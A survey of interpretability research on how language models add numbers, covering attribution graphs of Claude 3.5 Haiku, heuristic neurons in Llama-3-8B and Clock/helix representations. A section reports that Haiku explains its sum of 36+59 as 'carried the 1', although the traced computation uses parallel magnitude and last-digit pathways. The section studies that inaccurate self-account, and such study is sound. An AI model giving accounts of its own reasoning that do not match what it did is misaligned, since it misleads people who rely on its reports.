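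Two experiments support the idea that the model holds more information than it outputs. Pushing a final-layer vector along one of the paths changed the digit, and vectors near a gap needed a smaller push than those in the middle of a cluster. The researchers also built a correction method from two probes, one for the column's digit sum and one for $\Phi$. Replacing the model's digit when it didn't fit any plausible combination of the two raised accuracy per digit from 86.26% to 89.56%. In a variant, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true digit sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the weaker signal.

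On the $T=10$ circle, 9 and 0 are neighbours, but in Qwen's final layer they are far apart. The researchers use this distance to explain why the model rarely mistakes one for the other. This doesn't contradict the circles found in Llama, which appear in a middle layer, where the model is still computing. A final-layer vector has to match one output token. The researchers studied the layout mainly with probes and UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional map and can distort distances. They did not trace which heads or neurons produce the layout.

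When the tens digit is off by one, the whole answer is off by 10, which is also the most common size of error in GPT-J. The causes appear to differ. Qwen's mistakes are most common where a carry is uncertain. GPT-J's showed no link with carrying and fit a vote among possible answers in which the runner-up is 10 away from the correct one.

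## Parallel rough-size and last-digit pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL relies on one kind of signal for the size of a sum and another for its remainder. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, using a method that does not assume that the model represents numbers as waves or circles. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and traces the sum 36+59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a wide range of tasks. For addition, it examines where else Haiku uses the same machinery and how Haiku explains its answers.

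### Attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs with 30 million artificial neurons, which they call features. A feature in layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and can add to the estimated MLP output $\hat{y}$ of that layer and all later ones:

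$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training also penalises active features, so only about 235 are active on an average token, and many of them respond to something a person can name.

The replacement model is Haiku with these features in place of its MLPs. An attribution graph shows how the replacement model reaches its answer on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. The arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has strength $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times a weight, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the least influential parts of the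 graph and group similar features by hand.

The replacement model only approximates Haiku, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph includes the missing part as "error nodes", which feed into other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. With these corrections, the graph reproduces Haiku's output on the prompt exactly, though possibly by a different mechanism. The graph also uses Haiku's attention weights without explaining how they were computed, so it can show what a head copied from "36" to "=", but not why the head attended to "36". Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes.

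They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on Haiku itself. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal value and record what happens to later features and to the answer. The experiment's design makes the effect of one feature on the next almost certain to agree with the graph, so a change in the final answer is better evidence.

### Operand plots

To see exactly what each feature responds to in addition problems, the researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the "=" token on a grid, with $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other. They took this method from a study of neurons by Nikankin and colleagues.

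A feature for one particular operand gives a straight line parallel to an edge of the plot. A feature for sums near 92 gives a broad diagonal band, since pairs with the same sum, such as 40+52 and 50+42, lie on the same diagonal. A feature for sums that end in 5 gives thin diagonals ten steps apart. A feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 gives a grid of 100 dots. The researchers label the last feature "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit.

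Without these plots, the researchers first thought the "_6 + _9" feature was for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in ordinary text where it was active. They point out that such errors must be much worse for features about less clearly defined subjects, where no complete set of problems exists to check against.

### Two routes to 95

In the graph for 36+59, the following features lead to the answer:

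| Step | Magnitude pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the operands | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Lookup-table feature | "something near 36 plus something near 60" | "_6 + _9" |
| Result | "the sum is near 92" | "the sum ends in 5" |

The numbers in the magnitude column are approximate labels for broad features, so they don't add up exactly. Ameisen and colleagues count three paths because they split the rough one into low-precision and moderate-precision versions. The results combine in a feature for sums ending in 95, and together they give 95 the highest score. Many of the earlier features also affect the output directly. For example, the "_6 + _9" feature raises the score of every number ending in 5, and the low-precision features raise the score of every number in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the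 last layers.

The lookup-table features are needed for a mathematical reason. A feature's input before thresholding is a sum of contributions from the two operands, so it has the form $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$, plus a constant. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature that adds separate contributions from the two operands can't respond only to sums of 5. Its values for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its values for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same operands. If it is positive for the first two, it must also be positive for at least one of the others, whose sums are 4 and 6. Haiku therefore uses an intermediate step, with features for particular combinations, such as "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8", and a later "ends in 5" feature that takes input from them. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart. The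 proof doesn't cover Llama's neurons, which multiply two values, but Llama's period-10 neurons do a comparable job for the last digit.

The interventions mostly fit this picture. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a ones digit, the rest of the last-digit pathway weakened too, while the magnitude pathway, including "the sum is near 92", stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the operands' rough-size features had the opposite effect. With the ones-digit features for 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. With those for 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although 6+6 ends in 2. Because of this mismatch, the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits, but both answers stayed in the nineties.

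The features also broadly match the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, in which the line and the largest circle represent a number's size and the small circles represent its last digit. The match is incomplete because Haiku has features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, and no combination of a few waves describes those features.

### How accurate the rough estimate must be

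If the last-digit pathway is right, the candidates for 36+59 are 75, 85, 95, 105 and so on, and the magnitude pathway only has to pick one of them. Suppose the model takes the candidate nearest to its estimate $r$. With $s$ for the true sum, the answer is right whenever

$$|r - s| < 5.$$

An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so it gives the right answer. An estimate of 89 would give 85.

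An estimate based on the tens digits alone isn't precise enough to stay within the margin of 5. The next table shows how accurate a model would be if it rounded the operands in different ways and always knew the last digit. These figures are calculated, not measured in Haiku, and ties count as half right.

| Rounding method | Estimate for 36+59 | Nearest number ending in 5 | Correct among all 10,000 sums |
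|---|---|---|---|
| Tens digits only, plus 9 (the average sum of two ones digits) | 89 | 85 | 75% |
| To the nearest 10 | 100 | 95 or 105 | 74% |
| To the nearest 5 | 95 | 95 | 100% |

The answer in the first row is what a pupil would get by forgetting to carry the 1. No rule that uses only the two tens digits and the last digit of the answer can get more than 75% of sums right. The magnitude pathway therefore needs a little information about the ones digits. Rounding each operand to the nearest 5 changes it by at most 2, so the sum is off by at most 4.

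When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "_6 + _9" features, Haiku's answers spread over a range of about 5, so the remaining features were evidently precise enough to separate 95 from 85. This only hints at Haiku's actual precision, because the suppression pushes features to values they never normally take.

The magnitude pathway includes the carry implicitly. For 36 + 59, its estimate near 92 already contains the carry, because 36 and 59 exceed 30 and 50 by enough to push the total past 90. The carry can be recovered from the answer, 95, as $(95-5)/10 - (3+5) = 1$, but no step in the graph produces a separate 1 and adds it to the tens column. This implicit carry is similar to the "carry potential" that *The Shape of Addition* proposes for Qwen3-4B.

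The two proposals predict different mistakes. In Qwen, the hardest sums are those where the columns to the right come to about 10, such as 36+64. In the scheme for Haiku, every sum has the same margin of 5 on either side, so errors of 10 should have little to do with carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw this pattern in GPT-J. Haiku can't be used to test the prediction because it got all of these sums right. A better candidate is the small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the method, which had similar but less precise features and got 98.6% right.

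The reported interventions don't rule out a carry from the last-digit pathway. After the researchers removed or inserted digits, the resulting pairs, such as 9+9 or 6+6, still carried a 1. A sharper test would replace "_6 + _9" with a feature for 2 and 3, which also gives a last digit of 5 but no carry. If the answer changed to 85, the tens digit would depend on the last-digit pathway. But "the sum is near 92" survived the loss of the ones-digit features, which suggests that the answer would remain 95.

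### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature was also active in texts that aren't written as addition problems. One was a table of astronomical measurements listing the start and end of each period. The earlier periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes and the next one began at minute 6, so it should end at minute 45. Another was a spreadsheet with a column of costs in which $26,880 is followed by $35,820. In thousands, that is 26 plus about 9, and the next number begins with 35. (The paper gives the increase as $8,970, but the difference is $8,940.)

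One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959+36 = 1995. Apart from the century, this is the same sum as 36+59. In the graph for this citation, the researchers recognised five features from the plain additions. These worked with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

They then suppressed the lookup-table feature in the citation example. This had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the later sum features. Replacing the "_6 + _9" feature with a "_9 + _9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9+9=18.

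This is good evidence that Haiku has a general component for adding 6 and 9, rather than only a memory of sums in the format "a+b=". The evidence is narrow, though, because the researchers chose these texts by looking at where one feature was active, and the intervention covers only the citation. The graphs also leave out an important part of the task, which is how Haiku works out that it should add 36 to the year before the journal was founded. Lindsey and colleagues leave this to future work.

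Sometimes the sum is only an intermediate step. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4+5 directly promote the output "9", as they would in a plain addition. But other features respond to the multiplication that follows, and when these are active, the 4+5 features also activate later ones that use the 9 to get to 27. Based on a single graph, the researchers think this may be a general strategy, in which the same lookup features serve different calculations and contextual features determine what happens to the result.

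### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt, so phrasing the question in words had not made Haiku switch to the carrying method it described.

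The reply is right that Haiku combines the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows the result as "ends in 5", not as 15. The graph has no step that adds the tens as 3+5+1, and has an estimate of the whole sum instead. Part of Haiku's computation is in the error nodes, so the graph can't rule out carrying elsewhere. It does show that the reply leaves out the route by which most of the traced information about size reaches the answer.

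Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests why Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic doesn't match its method. Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, and people write about carrying. But it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" directly, with no such explanations to copy. Training rewarded it for correct answers and for plausible explanations, but nothing forced the explanations to describe how it got the answers.

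This explanation is plausible but untested. The transformer architecture allows a truthful answer, since later tokens can draw on what the model computed at earlier ones. The features that produced 95 were still available when Haiku explained how it got the answer, but one exchange can't show whether it used them. People's reports of how they calculate aren't fully reliable either.

### Whether models can report on their own processing

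Researchers have since tried to define what a truthful report would require. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model describing how it wrote a piece of creative text is not introspecting. They accept a model correctly inferring its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, as a minimal example of introspection, though presumably one without conscious experience. Haiku's account of carrying resembles the first case, since anyone who knows the school method could have written it without access to the model.

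*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of Haiku, sets stricter conditions. A self-report counts as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- It describes the internal state accurately.
- It depends causally on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report.
- The influence runs inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
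- The model registers the state internally before putting it into words.

Haiku's reply fails the first criterion. Lindsey acknowledges that models can misdescribe how they calculate and that some apparent introspection is invented. The positive evidence comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Claude models noticed with more than trivial accuracy. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same four criteria, compares runs with and without such injections, and varies where in the prompt they occur. It finds a causal link between the injected change and the report. The prompt text is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't have detected the change by reading it.

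Others think that these results prove less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) concludes that when a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from its own activations, its success doesn't show privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that it couldn't get in some more ordinary way. The paper also calls Lindsey's conclusion about injected concepts too strong. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists several findings in favour of self-knowledge, such as that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but repeats a warning from Morris and Plunkett (2025) that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. If Haiku did carry digits, its reply about carrying would be accurate but might still only imitate a textbook.

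*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that without an independent record of what happened inside a model, a true report and one that only sounds true get the same score. It therefore changes one known internal object and asks the model what changed, using sham changes as a control. It reports more than 78,000 such measurements on models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Addition would suit this kind of test. A researcher could suppress the "_6 + _9" feature, or force a model to add in some other way, and see whether the model's explanation changes.

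Even the favourable results provide little evidence about Haiku's explanation of 36+59. A model can notice that something has disturbed its activations just by detecting an anomaly. To explain a sum correctly, it would have to describe several sequential or parallel steps in an undisturbed computation, which it might well be unable to do even if it can detect anomalies.

### Looking for the pathways in open models

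This account depends on the attribution graph of Haiku being roughly right. Outside researchers can't check the graph directly because Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights. But Anthropic has released an open-source library, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for making attribution graphs of open models.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task whose answer was partly known. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and analysed how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be larger than 11. The transcoders found relevant features, including several that favour large numbers. Some of these promoted the same late years regardless of the starting year, unlike the neurons that earlier work had found. The result supports the method in general, but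 the task doesn't involve addition.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) looked for the pathways more directly but did not find them. It had a language model label and group the features in graphs for about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Only 12 of the 1,885 resulting groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. The rest had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". This probably reflects the labelling more than the models, since human researchers also mislabelled addition features until they had operand plots. Also, in the two example graphs, the model writes one digit at a time and the graph covers only the first digit of the answer, such as the 5 of 519, so there is no reason to expect the last-digit pathway to appear.

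Neither attempt reproduces the two pathways. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ask a related question about how far to trust the features in any such graph. They built graphs of the same model from transcoder features and from its real neurons, and the two kinds of graph overlapped strikingly. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single real neuron. Such features account for about half or more of all activity in the late layers of most of these models, so much of what appears in a graph of those layers as a learned feature is a neuron the model already had. These features also reappear when the researchers retrain the transcoder from a different starting point, while the other features vary more from run to run. Haiku's transcoder has a different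 design, so the proportions may not carry over.

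## Neurons that act as rules of thumb, and whether they amount to an algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues took their operand plots from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, an earlier study of single neurons. In it, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a robust algorithm or by memorising sums from their training data. They concluded that the models do neither and instead combine many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

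The study used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning. The prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division of numbers from 0 to 300, with answers that fit into one token. Llama-3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. The two older models did far worse. Pythia got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J got 23% and 9%. Most of the detailed work is on Llama-3-8B.

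### A circuit for four operations

To find the circuit, the researchers patched one attention head or MLP at a time in prompts such as "226−68=", using values from another random prompt such as "21+17=". Very few heads mattered. Head 21 of layer 16 copies the first number to the last position, head 13 of layer 15 copies the second number, and head 2 of layer 2 copies the operator. All four operations use these three heads. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, and multiplication needs 20.

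The circuit's average faithfulness is 0.96. The formula for faithfulness has the same form as the one Rai and colleagues use, but it is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. This ratio can be high even when the model answers wrongly. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, for example, the ratio is 0.95. So a faithfulness of 0.96 means that the right answer's logit is the highest or close to it, not that the circuit gets 96% of prompts right.

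A linear probe could read the answer at the "=" position only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers studied the MLP neurons in the last 16 layers. They patched each neuron separately and ranked the neurons by effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, roughly 1.5%, and setting the layer's other neurons to their averages still gave high faithfulness. The ranking depends on the operation, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

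### From activations to rules

Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron's input weights as a condition and its output vector as a consequence. A "direct" heuristic responds to a combination of both operands and raises the logits of matching answers. An "indirect" heuristic responds to only one operand, and its output is mostly useful to later neurons.

By looking through activation plots, the researchers arrived at five types of rule:

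| Type | The neuron fires when | Example in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Layer 24, neuron 12439: differences from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Layer 17, neuron 1463: operands that leave 2 after division by 5 |
| Pattern | The digits match a template | Layer 31, neuron 2919: sums with a tens digit of 6 |
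| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Layer 30, neuron 8806: promotes 0 in subtraction |
| Multiple results | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | Layer 24, neuron 9306: quotients 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

A program then tested every important neuron against every rule:

1. It records the neuron's activation at "=" for all pairs of numbers.
2. For a direct heuristic, it multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer for that pair.
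3. It counts the prompts that the rule covers. If there are $k$, it takes the $k$ prompts with the highest values.
4. If at least 60% of these are prompts that the rule covers, the neuron gets the label. A neuron can have several labels.

For example, 4,216 subtractions of numbers up to 300 have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron counts as a neuron for that range if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 prompts that activate it most strongly are among those subtractions.

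This method labeled 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation. The 60% threshold is strict for some rules and loose for others. Only about 9% of subtractions with a non-negative result fall between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that range would score about 9%. But half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to parity already scores about 50% on that rule, and a slightly stronger response to even numbers is enough for the label. The researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, because nobody knows the true labels.

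The researchers also acknowledge that people defined the categories, and that a model may divide up numbers in ways people wouldn't think of. The program tests only some of the possible ranges, so a neuron that fires for second operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200". Neuron 1647 of layer 29 has the label "result divisible by 8", yet the ten numbers it promotes most are all divisible by 16. The unlabelled 9% of neurons respond to patterns the researchers couldn't name, which may also be rules.

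### 226 − 68 as a sum of small votes

The right answer to 226−68 is 158. No single neuron has to identify it. With $n_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, the late MLPs' direct contribution to the logit of a candidate $c$ is roughly

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_i n_i(226, 68)\, v_i(c),$$

where $v_i(c)$ is the logit that the output vector of neuron $i$ gives to $c$. In a simplified version, five rules apply to 158, and each adds 1 to every number that satisfies it. The first belongs to the range neuron in the table above. The other four are of types that the researchers found, with made-up strengths.

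| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every rule also supports wrong answers, but each wrong answer lacks support from at least one rule. A lead of 1 makes 158 only about 2.7 times as probable as 168, so the model needs many more than five neurons to answer confidently. The lookup-table features in Haiku would fit into this scheme as pattern rules that cover both operands.

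The scheme also needs earlier neurons that determine which rules apply. Part of this happens in the first layer, where one neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. Later neurons can combine such properties of the two operands.

### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should mainly reduce accuracy on prompts to which that rule applies. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with that label to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that fit the rule, and by less on the others.

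The researchers give two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse. Some neurons miss many of the prompts that their rule should cover, and for any prompt, other rules still support the right answer. In the second experiment, they therefore chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt. They used the operands and the right answer to list all the rules that apply, then removed the neurons that match those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that don't apply. The difference appeared in all four models and was clearest in the two Llamas.

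These experiments show that the labels predict which neurons a prompt depends on. But they don't test whether the rules combine in an "unordered" way, as the researchers say they do. A neuron that acts through a later neuron would pass the same test, and the researchers' indirect heuristics seem to work that way.

To find out why Llama-3-8B gets some answers wrong, the researchers compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. On average, more neurons had rules that matched the incorrectly answered prompts, so a shortage of matching rules doesn't seem to cause the errors. The matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support when the model was wrong, which may contribute to the errors. But the effect and the sample are both small, and the comparison doesn't explain why the support is weaker.

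Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the rules develop by analysing saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The step 23,000 version was the earliest with good arithmetic by their standard. The neurons labelled at the end acquired their labels gradually. Across the earlier stages, the neurons that would keep their labels accounted for 79% of the effect of all labelled neurons on average. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

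The analysis of Pythia's training found no sign of an earlier method that the rules later replaced. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' small network memorised its training sums before the Clock circuit took over. However, the analysis can't rule out such a change before step 23,000, and Pythia is still poor at arithmetic at the end of training.

### The same neurons in code and word problems

Llama-3-8B gets 75.4% of a set of multiplications right when they are written in symbols, 96.9% when written in Python code and 65.3% when written as word problems. Either each format uses its own neurons, or the same neurons receive better input in some formats. To find out which, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) applied the bag-of-heuristics method to all three formats in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models.

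For each format and operation, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards with a fast gradient-based estimate, then re-ranked the top 2,000 in each layer by actually patching them. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and declined further down the ranking.

They then kept only the shared neurons and set all other late MLP neurons to their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they built the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format. Removing the shared neurons did great damage, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. Attention and the early layers ran normally in these tests, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last stage of the calculation. This fits the results of Mamidanna and colleagues, whose stripped-down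 Llama could solve addition problems written in symbols but failed on code and word problems. The routes that bring the numbers to the last position apparently differ between formats more than the neurons that combine them do.

Naganna and colleagues also looked for problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

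They conclude that such failures come from differences in activation within one shared circuit. The transfer experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. The activations were copied from a run that got the right answer, in the layers where the answer forms, so they may simply carry that answer over. The result does show that the neurons mean much the same in both formats, but the original failure could have happened earlier, for instance when the model copied the operands.

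The labels are less stable than the neurons. Of the 784 shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B, 594 received a label in at least one format. About 54% of these had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, compared with 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, the figure was 20% to 25%. Partial overlap was much higher, so a neuron typically keeps some of its labels and gains or loses others, possibly because a small change in activation can push it over the 60% cut-off.

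### One neuron, two descriptions

Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use Fourier features, but say these only partly explain how the models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with the rest of that account, and describe the models' use of the Clock as "striking evidence" that training on ordinary text produces real mathematical algorithms. Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model of the same size.

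Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same thing. Take a neuron tuned to 180° on the $T=10$ circle, the position of every number that ends in 5. Before the nonlinear function, its activation for a sum $s$ is $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$:

| Last digit of the sum | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the nonlinear function | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
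| With negative values cut off | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a threshold of 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a high enough threshold, the neuron fires only when the result ends in 5, which makes it a clear example of a heuristic. But the classification program would also label it a heuristic in the middle row. The program picks the prompts with the highest activations, as many as there are sums ending in 5. These are exactly the sums ending in 5, so the overlap is 100%. The label therefore doesn't distinguish a neuron that fires only at 5 from one whose activation is a smooth wave that peaks there.

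The translation also works in the other direction. A strict "ends in 5" rule is a sum of waves:

$$[s \text{ ends in } 5] = \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \cos\frac{2\pi k(s-5)}{10} + \frac{1}{10}\cos\big(\pi(s-5)\big).$$

The left side is 1 if $s$ ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. The waves on the right have periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues found strong waves at four of these five periods in GPT-2 XL's number scores. So finding such waves, or neurons with sharp rules, doesn't rule out either heuristics or circles. The 28 Llama neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* fit both descriptions, since one could call their repeating patterns remainder rules.

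The two descriptions don't match for some other rules. In the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons, all waves have periods that divide 100. If the first number goes from 32 to 132 to 232 while the second stays at 33, the waves don't change and the linear terms change by the same amount each time. Of the three sums, the neuron's input can then be highest at 65 or 265, but never at 165. A neuron with a single peak around 165 needs something that the formula lacks, such as a wave with a longer period. Llama's neurons multiply two values, so they could produce such a peak if one value rises with the result and the other falls. The formula was made for numbers below 100, where this problem doesn't arise. The multiplication rules include remainders after division by 13, which have no counterpart on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

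In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose a third reading, in which the heuristics are fragments of circuits for single digits. Using three-digit sums without carries, they looked for MLP neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds column, then replaced one group's activations with those from another prompt. For example, replacing the units group's activations in 347+231 (578) with those from 261+512 (773) should change the answer to 573. Llama-3-8B gave the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

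They plotted the strongest neurons in each group and found the familiar rules. The units group included a neuron for even results, and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999. They conclude that a rule and a structured mechanism "need not be mutually exclusive". The agreement is partly due to how the neurons were selected, since a search for neurons sensitive to the hundreds digit will find neurons that respond to ranges of results. The groups are also hard to compare with a bag of 200 neurons because they are very large, together covering about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average.

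### Memorisation, heuristic, algorithm

Whether the models run an algorithm depends on what "algorithm" means, and the two groups define it differently. There are 90,601 possible addition problems with two whole numbers from 0 to 300. The definitions below distinguish the three terms.

- Memorisation stores an answer for each pair separately. Deleting the entry for 36+59 leaves 37+59 untouched, and a pair without an entry has no answer.
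- A heuristic links a condition on the operands to a set of likely answers. It covers many pairs, including pairs that the model never saw in training, but it doesn't determine the answer and may misfire.
- An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps, in which each step uses the operands or earlier results. If every step runs without error, it gives the right answer for every pair in its range.

A single network can combine memorised answers with general rules. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, and the models learned to reproduce those wrong answers while still solving other problems. These memorised errors were stored in small changes to neurons that otherwise followed general rules. Restoring the activations from before the memorisation mostly removed the errors, and accuracy on other problems returned to 100%. Nikankin and colleagues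 use "memorized heuristics" differently, to mean that the model has memorised the rules and not the answers.

They count imperfect accuracy as evidence against an algorithm. Under the definition above, it isn't strong evidence, because a network can run the right steps imprecisely, just as a person can make a mistake in long addition while still using the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat GPT-J's errors this way.

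Neurons that each contribute only a small vote could still form an algorithm. Ten rules for the last digit, together with a rule for every block of ten consecutive numbers, would determine every answer. The noisy neurons that He and colleagues studied in small networks add up to a precise mechanism, and the Clock's scoring step also sums votes. The distinction between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm depends on whether the votes form a complete system and whether they draw on a common intermediate result.

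### Where the two accounts predict different things

| Question | Bag of heuristics | Clock algorithm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one internal representation of the sum feed the later layers? | No, many neurons contribute separately | Yes | Yes for GPT-J and, in layer 18, for Llama-3.1-8B |
| Which sums suffer if the "ends in 5" neurons are removed? | Those ending in 5 | Also those ending in 4 and 6, a little less | Tests only compared sums that fit a rule with sums that don't |
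| Which patterns can neurons follow? | Any useful one | A line and waves with the helix periods | Both occur |
| Which wrong answers are typical? | Depends on which rules are weak for that prompt | Off by 10, whatever the operands | Off by 10 in GPT-J; slightly weaker votes in Llama-3-8B |

The first row is the most important because a set of unrelated rules would give no reason to expect that patching in helix($a+b$) works in GPT-J, or that patching a sum from a month question into an addition prompt works in Llama. These results are the best evidence that addition passes through a common intermediate step, as an algorithm requires. They don't show that this step is part of the Clock algorithm, because the evidence doesn't yet include the Clock's multiplication.

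To answer the second question, a researcher would have to remove the neurons for a single digit and measure the damage separately for each last digit. The existing ablations can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict more damage to the sums that fit the rule.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that their periodic formula best fits the neurons with the greatest effect. A neuron that reads a wave with a certain period often promotes answers that repeat with the same period. They add that the curves of promoted answers are too complex to describe with simple trigonometric functions, and that some have a period of 200, perhaps to separate numbers below 100 from those above. These findings don't rule out the range rules.

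The fourth comparison is not entirely fair because the studies gave the models different tasks. GPT-J scored 80.5% in the Clock study, which used numbers below 100 and instructed the model to output only a number. It scored 23% in the heuristics study, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instruction. The model may use a method that works below 100 and a rougher one for larger numbers.

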